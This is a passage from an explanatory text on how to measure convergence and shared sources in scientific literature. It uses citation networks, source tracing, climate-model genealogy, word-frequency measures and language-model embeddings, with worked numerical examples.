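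Reference lists can also become more alike simply because a field has grown. Chu and Evans argued this in "Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science" (2021), which analysed 90 million papers. *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, a response by an immunologist, summarises their argument. As a field receives more investment and publishes more, new papers receive a smaller share of its citations, and the canon, the set of works that everyone cites, becomes harder to challenge.

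The likely reason is that researchers can't read everything published in a large field. A researcher can sample a few hundred new papers a year and notice an unusual one, but when there are tens of thousands, the researcher has to rely on works that colleagues already know, which adds to those works' citations.

A canon makes bibliographic coupling harder to interpret. Suppose two papers with 30 references each share ten classics that everyone cites, and their other references are unrelated. Their cosine similarity is 10/30, or about 0.33, almost the same as for the two papers with 12 shared references. Analysts can reduce the problem by giving less weight to works that most of the field cites. But they should not discard these works if the aim is to find a common source of error, because a mistake in a classic could mislead more people than a mistake in an obscure paper.

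The immunologist agrees with Chu and Evans and thinks that information overload has changed the culture of immunology, but this is one person's experience, not an independent test. A later paper, *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, notes that research teams have become larger and science more bureaucratic, and that the effects of these trends on fields are still unclear. If teams grew at the same time as fields did, the number of papers may not be the only reason it is hard for new work to gain attention.

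A field can also keep citing the same classics while widening its topics, as the long-run rise in Milojević's phrase counts suggests. Chu and Evans's result is therefore best understood as evidence that researchers in large fields converge in their sources, but it does not establish that they converge in their topics or conclusions.

### How much clustering chance would produce

If researchers in a field with two camps chose collaborators at random, the expected share of collaborations within a camp would rise as the camps became less equal in size. With an 80/20 split, it would be 68 per cent.

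The share of collaborations that cross a disciplinary divide is a widely quoted figure. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, reported that over 80 per cent of collaborations in AI safety and AI ethics stay within one of the two fields. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on these subjects. They classed a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if all its keywords came from one list, and as mixed otherwise.

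Authors were labelled the same way, based on all their papers. The co-authorship analysis covers the 4,564 people with at least two papers, of whom 27 per cent were pure safety, 22 per cent pure ethics and 51 per cent mixed. Overall, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within a camp. The share was 73.5 per cent among collaborations involving a safety researcher and 68.2 per cent among those involving an ethics researcher.

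Roytburg and Miller compared these results with networks in which they had shuffled the labels or the links. They report that the difference was statistically significant, but not what share of collaborations stayed within a camp after shuffling. To estimate that share, we first have to work out which collaborations they counted. If 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' collaborations are with each other, then for every 100 of those there are 36 with someone else. If all 36 are with ethics researchers, and ethics researchers have no other outside links, the 68.2 per cent share for ethics implies 77 collaborations within ethics. Then 177 of 213 collaborations stay within a camp, which is exactly 83.1 per cent.

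Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a camp. If they left them out, safety researchers make up 55 per cent of the remaining authors and ethics researchers 45 per cent, so about 51 per cent of collaborations would fall within a camp by chance. The observed 83 per cent is far higher, but in that case it would describe only the half of authors who keep to one subject, who are the most likely to work within a single camp.

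The labels cause the same problem as in the salt study, because they come from the same papers that create the links. Two people whose only papers are two safety papers they wrote together must both count as safety researchers. Shuffling the labels removes this automatic agreement, so some of the gap between 51 and 83 per cent would appear even if nobody preferred to work within their own camp.

The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lay on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between the safety and ethics camps, and Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the two depends on a few people. But the figure was still 86.4 per cent with shuffled labels, so most of this concentration comes from the general shape of the network, where a few prolific people connect everyone else.

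The number of co-authorship links between researchers is better evidence of a divide. Chains of up to five links connected 16.9 per cent of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were shuffled. But they connected only 15.0 per cent of pairs within ethics, so ethics researchers were slightly less likely to be connected to each other than to safety researchers.

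Co-authorship is also only indirect evidence of shared assumptions. *Network analysis to evaluate the impact of research funding on research community* points out that people can work together without sharing standards for good research, although their collaborations show where ideas could travel. Roytburg and Miller say their network measures social and institutional separation, and that people in the two camps may still read each other's work.

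A smaller map from 2026 shows a more connected AI safety field. Social science PhD students collected 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions, and asked the field's researchers to check the list. More than 95 per cent of the authors belonged to a single connected network. Institutions showed almost no preference for collaborators of their own type, such as universities for other universities. The students described the field as a trading zone, in which different kinds of institution exchange knowledge and resources but remain independent.

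The two results are compatible, because the students compared types of institution within AI safety, while Roytburg and Miller compared safety with ethics. The samples also differ greatly. The students chose papers by hand, starting from landmark works and expert reading lists, to represent what practitioners regard as the canon. One reader objected that 200 papers were too few and said that adding the output of the field's training and fellowship programmes would raise the total to 400 or 500. Another pointed out that about 5,000 papers cited a single paper on the list, and that the choice of canon shapes the conclusions.

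The students agreed that a larger sample would be a useful check, but they feared that a keyword search would distort a field with such varied participants. They also accepted that universities might look too central, because people on fellowships may list their university as their affiliation. The connectedness also needs a baseline, because one shared author is enough to join two papers, so papers with many authors can easily form a single network. The students have considered mapping another field with close ties to industry for comparison.

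## Common sources behind apparently separate studies

Two papers with no references in common can still depend on the same measurement, if each cites a different review and both reviews took the figure from one old report. Bibliographic coupling would give such a pair a score of zero. Source tracing can find the connection, because it follows a single claim or figure back through the literature:

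1. Choose a claim or figure that is precise enough to recognise in different papers.
2. Collect the papers that state it.
3. In each paper, find the work cited for that claim and ignore the other references.
4. Do the same with the cited work, and continue until you reach original data or a paper that offers no support for the claim.
5. Count the distinct origins, treating two publications of the same data as one.

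Suppose 20 papers give the same figure, and 14 of them got it from one experiment, four from a second and two from a third. Because most of the papers depend on the first experiment, the effective number of origins is 1 / (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²), or about 1.9, rather than three.

### Water use in electricity generation

Vaca-Jimenez, Gerbens-Leenes and colleagues (2021), in *Unreflective use of old data sources produced echo chambers*, traced figures for the fresh water needed to produce a unit of electricity. Planners use these figures, called water intensities, to judge whether a country has enough water for a given mix of power stations.

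The team assessed 2,426 publications, of which 854 were peer-reviewed. They started with keyword searches and added works that appeared more than three times in the reference lists of the papers they had found. They also merged reports with later journal articles that gave the same results. For each study of water intensities, they checked the methods section and supplementary material to see where the figures came from, then followed the citations to the publication where the figures first appeared.

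Seven papers supplied the water intensities for 76 per cent of the papers in the sample, and three of the seven supplied them for 62 per cent. These three were reviews, published in 1994, 2012 and 2013, that compiled American reports from the 1970s and 1980s. Power stations have changed since then, and their water use also depends on climate and geography. Yet only a quarter of the studies used data from the country they were about, while 40 per cent used American data instead. The origin was sometimes hard to see, as in a study of Spain that took its figures from Spanish publications, although some of those figures came from an American research institute.

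Reviewers also counted the same data more than once. A 2019 review listed 40 sources for the water use of coal-fired power stations, but 60 per cent of them were connected to one another. It used the 1994 review's figures directly and again through a chain of four later papers.

Suppose a report gives a water intensity of 2 litres per kilowatt-hour. A second paper averages this with a new measurement of 3 and reports 2.5. If a reviewer then averages both papers' figures with a third measurement of 4, treating all three as independent, the result is 2.83, and the first report has half the total weight. The average of the three measurements (2, 3 and 4) is 3. The double counting is easy to miss because 2.5 looks like a new result.

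Repetition of this kind makes a figure seem more certain than it is. An average of old values always lies within their range, so adding it to the collection can't widen the range. Two recent reviews concluded that adding new sources had not changed the ranges. Vaca-Jimenez and colleagues reply that this could be because researchers kept using the same data.

Vaca-Jimenez and colleagues call the result an echo chamber, but by Nguyen's definitions it is closer to an epistemic bubble, because it involves repetition and omission rather than distrust. For example, a 2015 study with first-hand data from 19 Chinese coal-fired power stations had only nine citations, and only one of the citing papers used its figures. Vaca-Jimenez and colleagues conjecture that journals may reject new figures that differ from the familiar ones, which would be a sign of distrust.

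### How citations can create authority

A claim can also become established when most of the evidence behind it is weak or contested. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) examined a claim about inclusion body myositis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein damages the fibres.

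Greenberg searched 766 papers, found 242 that discussed the claim, and collected every statement about it along with the works cited in support. A second investigator checked the extraction for 17 per cent of the papers, including all those with original data. The network had 675 citations, of which 636 were supportive, 18 neutral and 21 critical.

Ten papers contained original data on the claim. Four supported it, all from a single laboratory, and two of those probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted it. In three of these, from independent laboratories, 28 of 35 patients had no affected muscle fibres, and the other seven had five or fewer, although a typical tissue section contains thousands. The four supportive papers nevertheless received 94 per cent of the 214 citations to the original data.

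Greenberg named several distortions:

- Citation bias is a statistically significant difference in how often people cite the papers with original data, in this case according to whether the data supported the claim.
- Amplification is the growth of support for a claim through citations to papers that contain no data on it, such as reviews.
- Invention is the creation of apparent facts through citation. For example, some papers stated as fact what the cited work had only proposed as a hypothesis.
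- Diversion is citing a work but changing its meaning. Three papers cited one study as confirming the claim, although it had found no beta amyloid in three of its five patients and only a few affected fibres in the others.

Two of the six neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the four famous ones, and its members never cited one of the two again, so the citation bias was not directed against a rival laboratory. Citation bias can also be unintentional. In the 2019 lecture *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a researcher on children's language problems recalls regularly citing three twin studies that agreed with one another. For a year or two, the researcher forgot to mention a fourth study with very different results, despite having worked with the people who conducted it.

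To measure amplification, Greenberg counted citation paths, the chains of citations that lead from one paper to another. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, while supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. Four reviews by one research group lay on 95 per cent of all the paths. Paths multiply in any literature that cites reviews, so the total is less alarming than it sounds. A new paper that cites three reviews, each citing the same four experiments, adds 12 paths to those experiments even if it reports no new data. The concentration on four reviews is more informative because it shows how few people selected the evidence that later readers saw.

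In one example of invention, some papers claimed that beta amyloid builds up before other changes in the muscle, which would make it a plausible cause of the disease. Greenberg found 37 citations supporting this claim, but nine of them led to papers that did not address timing. In *Micropublications*, Clark, Ciccarese and Goble (2014) proposed a machine-readable format that would link each claim to its data or citations, so that software could follow chains of citations. One diagram in *Micropublications* traces the timing claim back to founding papers that contain no supporting data.

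Greenberg also simulated a network in which every supportive statement acknowledged the critical results available at the time. In that network, an algorithm like those search engines use to rank web pages rated five of the six neglected papers as authorities. This shows that the claim's standing depended on selective citation, but not that the claim was false. Researchers continued to debate whether it was true. Benveniste, Stenzel and colleagues (2015) argued in *Amyloid deposits and inflammatory infiltrates in sporadic inclusion body myositis* that inflammation comes before degeneration.

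### Rival camps with different evidence

When opposing camps draw on different evidence, each may be interpreting its own studies correctly. Tracing the sources then shows too little overlap between the camps, unlike in the water literature, where it showed too much.

In the salt controversy, where citations showed a moderate preference for like-minded papers, Trinquart and colleagues also compared the evidence in ten systematic reviews. A systematic review is supposed to find all the relevant studies by a stated method, so reviews of the same question should include many of the same studies. Together the ten reviews included 48 primary studies. If one review included a study, the probability that another review also included it was only 27 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 20 to 34), and for randomised trials it was 15 per cent.

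For example, suppose three reviews include two studies each. All three include study B, and each adds one study that the others leave out. Checking each of the six selections against the other two reviews gives 12 comparisons. Only the three selections of study B have matches, two each, which makes six. The probability that a study in one review also appears in another is therefore 6 out of 12, or 50 per cent, although the three reviews share only one study.

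The reviews also tended to include studies that agreed with their own conclusions:

| Conclusion of the studies | Chance of inclusion in reviews with the same conclusion | Chance of inclusion in other reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Salt reduction is beneficial | 43.7% | 23.0% |
| Contradicts this | 41.5% | 14.4% |
| Inconclusive | 89.7% | 5.3% |

Some of the low overlap has innocent explanations. An early review could not include studies that were published later, and the primary studies covered different groups, from the general population to patients with heart failure. The pattern in the table doesn't show that reviewers chose studies to fit their views, because a reviewer who happened to find mostly supportive studies would reach a supportive conclusion in good faith.

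In *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence*, Leng (2018) classified 62 reviews from 1969 to 1984 by their view of four randomised trials and recorded which trials they cited. The trials, published between 1965 and 1968, tested whether changing the fat in the diet helped people who already had heart disease. Only the Oslo trial supported the diet. The evidence then stayed the same for many years, as no other trial qualified for the analysis before December 1984, when an expert panel at the US National Institutes of Health recommended eating less saturated fat.

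| View of the diet | Reviews | Cited only the Oslo trial | Cited all four trials | Share of possible citations made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive | 28 | 23 | 1 | 33% |
| Neutral | 17 | 1 | 6 | 68% |
| Unsupportive | 17 | 3 | 2 | 56% |

The last column is the number of actual citations divided by the number possible if every review had cited every trial. Supportive reviews made 37 of 112 possible citations. Recent analyses that combine the four trials have found no significant effect on heart attacks or deaths, so a reader who knew all the trials had less reason to recommend the diet than one who knew only the Oslo trial. Five of the 17 unsupportive reviews were also selective, citing only trials that supported their conclusions.

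Leng could not tell whether reviewers formed their opinions from the trials they knew or chose trials to suit their opinions. The table offers some support for the first explanation. All 27 reviews that cited a single trial cited Oslo, including three that opposed the diet and one that was neutral, so many reviewers may have known only this trial, the most famous of the four. Of these reviews, 85 per cent supported the diet, compared with 14 per cent of the 35 that cited at least one other trial. But the figures would be the same if supporters knew all four trials and mentioned only Oslo.

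Copied references could also explain how one trial came to dominate. Leng cites an estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury that people have read only about 20 per cent of the works they cite. If reviewers took their references from earlier reviews, they would also have repeated any omissions. The size of the literature is a less likely explanation, because there were only four trials to find.

Leng concludes that scientific disputes may sometimes come from different selections of evidence rather than different theories. But opponents can also cite the same work and interpret it in opposite ways. Beers, Nguyễn and colleagues (2023), in *Selective and deceptive citation in the construction of dueling consensuses*, compared how scientists and science communicators cited research on face masks during the COVID-19 pandemic. They defined communicators as everyone who wrote about masks for the public,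 from health agencies to conspiracy theorists.

Scientists tended to cite studies with similar methods together. Communicators cited largely the same studies but grouped them by whether they appeared to support masks. Supporters and opponents of masks both used one study of surgical masks and influenza. Supporters stressed that the masks blocked droplets, and opponents stressed that the masks did not stop smaller airborne particles. Source tracing would show that both arguments came from the same study, but someone would still have to read it to see which account was fair.

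### Climate models and their ancestors

Climate models leave a more detailed record of shared assumptions than papers do. A climate model is a computer program that simulates the atmosphere, usually together with the oceans and land. Some processes, such as the formation of individual clouds, are too small to simulate directly, so developers approximate them with formulas called parametrisations. A group that builds its model from another group's code inherits these formulas and the assumptions in them.

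*Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity* (Kuma, Bender and Jönsson, 2022) reconstructed the ancestry of 167 climate models. Of these, 114 had taken part in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which runs models under the same conditions so that researchers can compare them. Few modelling groups publish their source code, so the team relied mainly on scientific papers, project records and the groups' websites. They focused on the part of each model that simulates the atmosphere.

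A 2022 draft by Kuma and colleagues listed 14 families, each descended from one early model. Their revised version (Kuma et al., 2023) identified 12 main families. The number depends partly on judgement. In the draft, for example, the two largest families shared an ancestor, but the team separated them because they had split in the 1980s and had since become large and diverse.

By the draft's count, three families of related climate models supplied about 70 per cent of the model runs in CMIP's sixth phase, up from 52 per cent in the fifth. An ordinary average gives every run the same weight, so it favours large families. If three related models predict 5 degrees of warming and an unrelated model predicts 3, the ordinary average is 4.5 degrees. Giving each family equal weight lowers the average to 4.

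Reweighting made a large difference to estimates of climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Modellers estimate it by suddenly quadrupling the simulated carbon dioxide and following the temperature for 150 simulated years (Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium, 2024). The ordinary average was 0.47 degrees higher in the sixth phase than in the fifth. When Kuma and colleagues gave the oldest ancestors equal weight and divided each ancestor's weight among its descendants, branch by branch, the gap shrank to 0.06 degrees. Most of the apparent rise therefore came from including too many models from families that predict strong warming.

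Giving each family equal weight produced very similar results. Both methods also reduced the differences between the two phases in individual climate feedbacks (the processes that strengthen or weaken warming) by about 45 per cent, whereas giving each institute or country equal weight increased them. However, weighting by ancestry widened the gap between the phases in the direct effect of carbon dioxide on the planet's energy balance. Closer agreement between the phases also does not prove that the weighted averages are more accurate.

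### The effective number of climate models

Climate models can share errors even if their developers never shared code. In *On the Effective Number of Climate Models* (2010), Pennell and Reichler questioned the usual assumption that different models provide independent information. They compared 24 models from CMIP's third phase with observations from 1979 to 1999, using 35 quantities such as rainfall, cloud cover and wind.

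For each model, they calculated the error at every point on a map:

error = (simulated value − observed value) / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the observations at that point, which makes errors in rainfall and temperature comparable. They then calculated the correlation between every two models' error maps and put the results in a 24 × 24 table. If λ_i are the eigenvalues of this table, the effective number of models is

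M_eff = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

The result is 24 if the error maps are all uncorrelated and 1 if they are identical. If every pair of M models has the same correlation r, the formula simplifies to

M_eff = M / (1 + (M − 1)r²)

With 24 models and a correlation of 0.5, M_eff is about 3.6. The formula for dependent experts uses r instead of r² and gives only 1.9. The results differ because Pennell and Reichler's number measures how varied the errors are, whereas the formula for experts measures how precise the average is. Pennell and Reichler's number therefore overstates how reliable the average is when all the models share a positive correlation.

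Pennell and Reichler found an effective number of models between three and four when they used the full errors. When they removed the error pattern that the models had in common, to see how similar the models were in other respects, the effective number rose to about 7.5, or 9 by a second method. The lower figure is more relevant to someone deciding how much to trust the models' agreement, because the common error could make all the models wrong at once. But mistakes in the observations would also appear as a common error, so the lower figure may overstate how much the models share.

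Shared code explained only part of the similarity. After removing the common pattern, Pennell and Reichler found significantly correlated errors in nine pairs of models, and in each pair the models came from the same centre or shared code. Yet leaving out six of these models raised the effective number of models by less than 10 per cent. Pennell and Reichler suggest that modellers everywhere use similar resolutions, numerical methods and parametrisations. Twelve model families may therefore amount to fewer than 12 independent models.

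Even so, the average of all the climate models generally matches observations better than any single model does, according to RealClimate (2018), a blog by climate scientists. But the average still contains the errors the models share.

### When the common source is the best one

Researchers may share a source because it is better than the alternatives. Suppose one careful measurement has an error variance of 1, and five independent but cruder measurements have error variances of 10 each. The average of the five has a variance of 2, so the careful measurement alone is more precise than the other five combined. Combining all six with suitable weights is better still and reduces the variance to 0.67. But a hundred papers that reuse the careful measurement's result provide no more evidence than the first.

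The same problem affects the weighting of climate models. Kuma and colleagues point out that a group may build on an existing model because it thinks the model is good. Giving less weight to models descended from it then penalises a successful design and may keep the average away from the best account of the climate. Similarity in the models' results is no better a guide to weighting, since accurate models also produce similar results.

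Knowing why a source spread can help settle the matter. Some climate code spread because it was publicly available or widely licensed, while groups with private code mostly used it alone, so the size of a code family depends partly on access. American figures for water use spread because the United States had long studied water and electricity together, and many other countries did not require power companies to report their water use. Vaca-Jimenez and colleagues accept that repeating a source is not a fault in itself, especially where few data exist, but they object when researchers apply it to a different country or technology without discussing the limits.

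Comparing the old figures with new measurements is a more direct way to test a common source. For water use, recent first-hand data differ notably from the old figures, even in the United States, where most of those figures came from. A lack of data may justify the original choice of source, but not the continued use of the old figures where better ones are available.

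## Shared vocabulary and similarity of texts

Papers that cite none of the same sources may still use the same words. Analysts can look for convergence in the texts by counting words, using a language model to compare whole papers, or extracting individual claims.

### Word counts as a sign of consensus

Evans and colleagues measured consensus by how far a discipline's writing concentrates on a few words. They reasoned that researchers who agree on their main questions and methods will keep using the same terms, whereas rival schools will each use their own. The team sampled 5 per cent of the articles that eight disciplines published from 1991 to 2011, almost 168,000 in all, and counted the words in their titles and abstracts. The measure is

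consensus = 1 − H / ln V

Here H is the Shannon entropy, calculated from each word's share of the text, and V is the number of different words. The highest possible entropy with V words is ln V, so the score is 0 if all words are equally common. If a text has four different words, with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the score is 0.32.

In Kuhn's account, consensus on fundamentals lets researchers make discoveries quickly. To keep consensus and rapid discovery separate, Evans and colleagues divided the articles into three-year periods and compared each period with the one before in two ways:

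- Rapid discovery is the turnover of the whole vocabulary, regardless of how often people use each word. If two periods each have 10,000 different words and share 6,000 of them, the cosine similarity is 0.6 and the score is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.
- Stability is the cosine similarity with each word weighted by its number of uses, so it depends mostly on common words.

A discipline scores high on both if its main terms persist while rarer ones come and go. Evans and colleagues suggest that if its language stayed concentrated but the main terms changed, that could indicate a change of paradigm.

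The natural sciences generally scored higher than the social sciences on all three measures. For consensus, the ranking was close to the usual one from "hard" to "soft", with physics near the top and sociology and political science at the bottom. For stability, the order was physics, chemistry, mathematics, economics, biology, psychology, sociology and political science. Evans and colleagues suggest that economics ranked above biology because economists increasingly use mathematical models. The ranking for rapid discovery differed most from the usual one, with chemistry first, biology ahead of physics, and sociology and political science ahead of economics and psychology.

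Sample size may explain part of the ranking. The consensus score tends to rise as a sample grows, because common words accumulate faster than new ones appear. In a text so short that no word appears twice, all words are equally common, so the score is 0 regardless of how much the researchers agree. The physics samples had between 450,000 and 980,000 words per period, compared with 17,000 to 60,000 for political science. Evans and colleagues got similar results with broader samples and with phrases of up to five words, but samples of equal length, like those Milojević used, would be a better check.

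Researchers can also use concentrated language while disagreeing on conclusions. Both camps in the salt controversy write about sodium, blood pressure and heart disease. A field that argued only about these topics would have very concentrated language and could score high on consensus.

### Jargon distance

Terms that make communication easier within a field can make its papers harder for outsiders to read. Vilhena, Foster and colleagues (2014), in *Finding Cultural Holes*, measured how inefficient it is to read one field's text with another field's vocabulary. *Delineating Knowledge Domains in the Scientific Literature Using Visual Information* (2019) explains the measure with a writer and a reader who each have a codebook. An efficient codebook gives short codes to common terms and long codes to rare ones, so the same text takes more code when the reader's field rarely uses the writer's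 favourite terms.

Let p be a term's share of the text in the writer's field and q its share in the reader's field. The efficiency of communication is

E = (−Σ p log₂ p) / (−Σ p log₂ q)

E is the average code length with the writer's own codebook divided by the average length with the reader's. It equals 1 if the two fields use each term with the same frequency, and 1 − E can serve as the jargon distance.

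Suppose the writer's field uses three terms with shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The best binary codes for them have 1, 2 and 2 digits, an average of 1.5 digits per term. If the shares in the reader's field are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, its codes have 2, 2 and 1 digits, and the writer's text needs an average of 1.75 digits per term. The efficiency is 1.5 / 1.75, or 0.86, and the jargon distance is 0.14. The distance can differ when the two fields swap roles. If the reader's field never uses one of the writer's terms, the formula gives that term an infinitely long code, so an analyst has to assign every term at least a small share.

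Vilhena and colleagues used citations to divide papers in JSTOR, a digital library, into fields, then applied the measure to the papers' full texts. Communication was less efficient between fields further apart in the citation network, but how fast efficiency declined with distance depended on the field. They describe ecology as "balkanized by jargon" and the social sciences as relatively integrated.

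This can be consistent with the low consensus scores of the social sciences, because Evans and colleagues measured how concentrated the language is within a discipline, whereas Vilhena and colleagues compared the language of different fields. If the writing in two fields is spread over the same large vocabulary, each field has a low consensus score but the jargon distance between them is small.

An analyst could detect convergence in vocabulary by calculating the distance between two groups' word use in successive periods. The distances would need to be comparable across periods. *Using text analysis to quantify the similarity and evolution of scientific disciplines* (2017) notes that in some methods, the distance between physics and chemistry depends on whether the collection also includes anthropology. Its own measure compares the word frequencies of two fields directly and always lies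 between 0 and 1.

Two fields may also use the same word in different senses, and counting shared words then makes them look more similar than they are. Evans and colleagues give the example of "culture", which means different things to biologists and anthropologists. They argue that the surrounding words usually reveal the difference, and report that two-word phrases gave nearly the same results as single words.

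Other methods directly compare what words mean in different fields. *Quantification and Analysis of Scientific Language Variation Across Research Fields* (2018) finds the words closest in meaning to a term in each of two fields and compares the lists with the Jaccard index. For "culture", the list might include "petri" and "assay" in biology but "art" and "meaning" in sociology.

*Words as Gatekeepers* (Lucy, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) used software to sort the uses of each word by sense across hundreds of subfields, which revealed jargon that a count of specialised words would miss. Papers with more jargon nearly always had less impact in other disciplines, but the relation between jargon and overall citations varied by field.

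### Embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar content lie close together. A good embedding model places "heart attack" near "myocardial infarction", a similarity that word counts miss because the phrases share no words. Imel and Hafen (2025) used both approaches in *Density, asymmetry and citation dynamics in scientific literature*. Their word-count lists had roughly 17,000 numbers for each abstract, while those from SciBERT, a language model for scientific text, had 768.

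The usual distance between two embeddings is 1 minus their cosine similarity. If both embeddings are scaled to length 1, their similarity is found by multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results. For example, if three papers have the embeddings (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), the similarities are 0.8 for the first and second papers, 0 for the first and third, and 0.6 for the second and third. The distances are 0.2, 1 and 0.4, and their average is 0.53.

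If a paper at (0.6, 0.8) later replaces the third one, the distances become 0.2, 0.4 and 0.04, and the average falls to 0.21. The papers have become more alike, but we can't tell from these distances whether they converged in topics, methods or conclusions.

Imel and Hafen tested whether papers in crowded areas, where many similar papers already exist, receive more citations. They used five kinds of embedding for about 53,000 papers in nine disciplines. The separate effects were small and variable, but information about crowding consistently improved predictions of citation rates. Citations therefore do not seem to give researchers a strong direct reason to join crowded areas.

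### AI tools and the range of topics in science

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, used embeddings to compare research that uses AI tools with research that does not. They analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model used titles and abstracts to classify 310,957 of them (0.75 per cent) as using AI. Its classifications matched those of human experts well, scoring 0.875 out of 1. Most of the period predates large language models, so the results mainly concern older kinds of machine learning.

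To measure the range of topics, which they call "knowledge extent", Hao and colleagues took these steps:

1. Draw a sample of papers and obtain their embeddings from a model called SPECTER 2.0.
2. Average the embeddings to find the centre of the sample.
3. Find the paper farthest from the centre. Its distance from the centre is the knowledge extent.

They repeated this for 1,000 samples in each discipline. The median extent was 4.63 per cent smaller for AI papers than for other papers. AI papers had the smaller extent in all six disciplines and in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields.

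Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same earlier work cited each other 22 per cent less often when that work used AI. They conclude that AI helps individual scientists but narrows science as a whole. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations.

The finding that the range is smaller is well supported, but the conclusion about science as a whole is less certain because the result compares two sets of papers rather than one field at different times. Adding a narrow set of papers to a much larger, broader one does not remove any topics. AI narrows science only if it draws researchers away from topics they would otherwise have studied, and Hao and colleagues accept that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

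The selection of papers could also produce some of the difference. AI papers tend to mention neural networks or similar methods in their abstracts, which probably brings their embeddings closer together even if their subjects are unrelated. Papers chosen for another shared technique, such as electron microscopy, might also cover a smaller range than the rest. Comparing AI papers with such a group would be a fairer test.

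Knowledge extent also depends on a single paper in each sample, the one farthest from the centre. If four papers lie at distances of 2, 3, 3 and 4 from the centre and a fifth lies at 12, the extent is 12, but it would be much smaller without the fifth. Repeated sampling reduces this problem. Hao and colleagues also found that AI papers had lower entropy, meaning they were more concentrated in certain areas. But the 4.63 per cent is a difference in distance, so it doesn't mean that AI research covers 4.63 per cent fewer topics.

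Hao and colleagues also compared 590 million pairs of papers that cite the same earlier work. Pairs that did not cite each other (non-citing pairs) were usually farther apart than pairs that did (citing pairs), but the closest non-citing pairs were 76.5 per cent closer than the closest citing pairs. They interpret this closeness as a sign of overlapping research. However, there were ten times as many non-citing pairs, so chance alone would make their smallest distance smaller. A preprint and its published version would also be very close without citing each other, if both were in the database.

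In other results, however, an AI paper and the papers that build on it covered a range 3.46 per cent larger than a non-AI paper and its follow-ups. Hao and colleagues think AI research clusters in areas with plenty of data, since they found almost no relation between this clustering and funding priorities or a topic's existing prominence.

If they are right, AI could widen research where it supplies missing data. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, may be an example. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure increased by 15 to 40 per cent relative to research on proteins that already had one. They found no such shift in early-stage drug development.

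### Whether close neighbours share a research agenda

Conclusions drawn from embeddings also depend on what it means for two papers to be close. *Topic Is Not Agenda* (Yoo, 2026) checked this against citations. Yoo linked 3.58 million papers through direct citations, bibliographic coupling and co-citation, then used software to divide them into about 73,000 subfields containing about 329,000 smaller groups, which Yoo calls research agendas. For each of 1.6 million papers, Yoo found the ten nearest papers in the same domain with each of four embedding models, then checked which groups those papers belonged to.

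On average, 45 to 52 per cent of the papers nearest to a given paper were in its subfield, depending on the model, but only 15 to 21 per cent shared its agenda. Each row of the table gives the range across the four models. The last column gives the average number of papers in a paper's agenda, including the paper itself, among the 200,000 papers searched in each domain. It is calculated from the probability that two random papers share an agenda, which Yoo reports.

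| Domain | Nearest ten in the same subfield | Nearest ten in the same agenda | Average papers in the agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 59–68% | 23–32% | 92 |
| Computer science | 54–58% | 23–28% | 56 |
| Environmental and earth sciences | 51–59% | 18–24% | 47 |
| Materials science | 47–57% | 15–21% | 36 |
| Engineering | 46–54% | 14–19% | 19 |
| Biology | 39–47% | 12–18% | 23 |
| Chemistry | 36–46% | 9–15% | 22 |
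| Biomedicine | 26–32% | 8–12% | 18 |

One of Yoo's examples is a paper on ultraviolet light from a class of young stars. Its ten nearest papers were all about the same class of stars, but nine belonged to other research agendas, such as X-ray or infrared observation, and built on different literatures. Yoo suggests biomedicine did worst because its papers use words like "inhibitor", "receptor" and "pathway" for very different research, so papers on different drugs can look almost identical.

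Small agendas are another possible explanation. If fewer than ten other papers in the collection share a paper's agenda, no model can fill all ten places correctly. This must happen often in biomedicine, where the average agenda has only 18 papers, and much less often in physics. The figures for the ten nearest papers therefore exaggerate the failure, especially in domains with small agendas. But even the single nearest paper shared the agenda only 36 to 44 per cent of the time, so small agendas explain only part of the problem.

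Embeddings could therefore miss convergence within a subfield. If everyone studying these young stars switched to X-ray observation, the average distance between their papers might hardly change, because the papers were already close together.

The audit also raises a problem for Hao and colleagues' study of AI tools, since a model from the SPECTER2 family did worst overall. The problem is less serious for knowledge extent, which covers whole disciplines, than for their conclusion that AI seems to make researchers "converge on the same solutions to known problems". That conclusion requires distinguishing between problems within a subfield.

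Citation groups are only a proxy for research agendas, as Yoo accepts. A mismatch between text and citations may come from a flaw in the embedding, but it may also occur because two groups are doing the same work without knowing about each other, as critics have alleged about interpretability research and natural language processing. An analyst could look for such cases, and so for possible epistemic bubbles, among papers with very similar texts but unrelated reference lists.

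### When shared words hide disagreement

Two texts can be almost identical and still contradict each other. "Human cells have 48 chromosomes" and "human cells have 46 chromosomes" differ by one numeral. In an example from Wright and colleagues, an embedding model gave a similarity of 0.94 to a statement that Claude Shannon is the father of information theory and a statement that he is not. The similarity was 0.81 when the second statement instead credited him with quantum theory. A measure based on such similarities could count two opposing camps as one.

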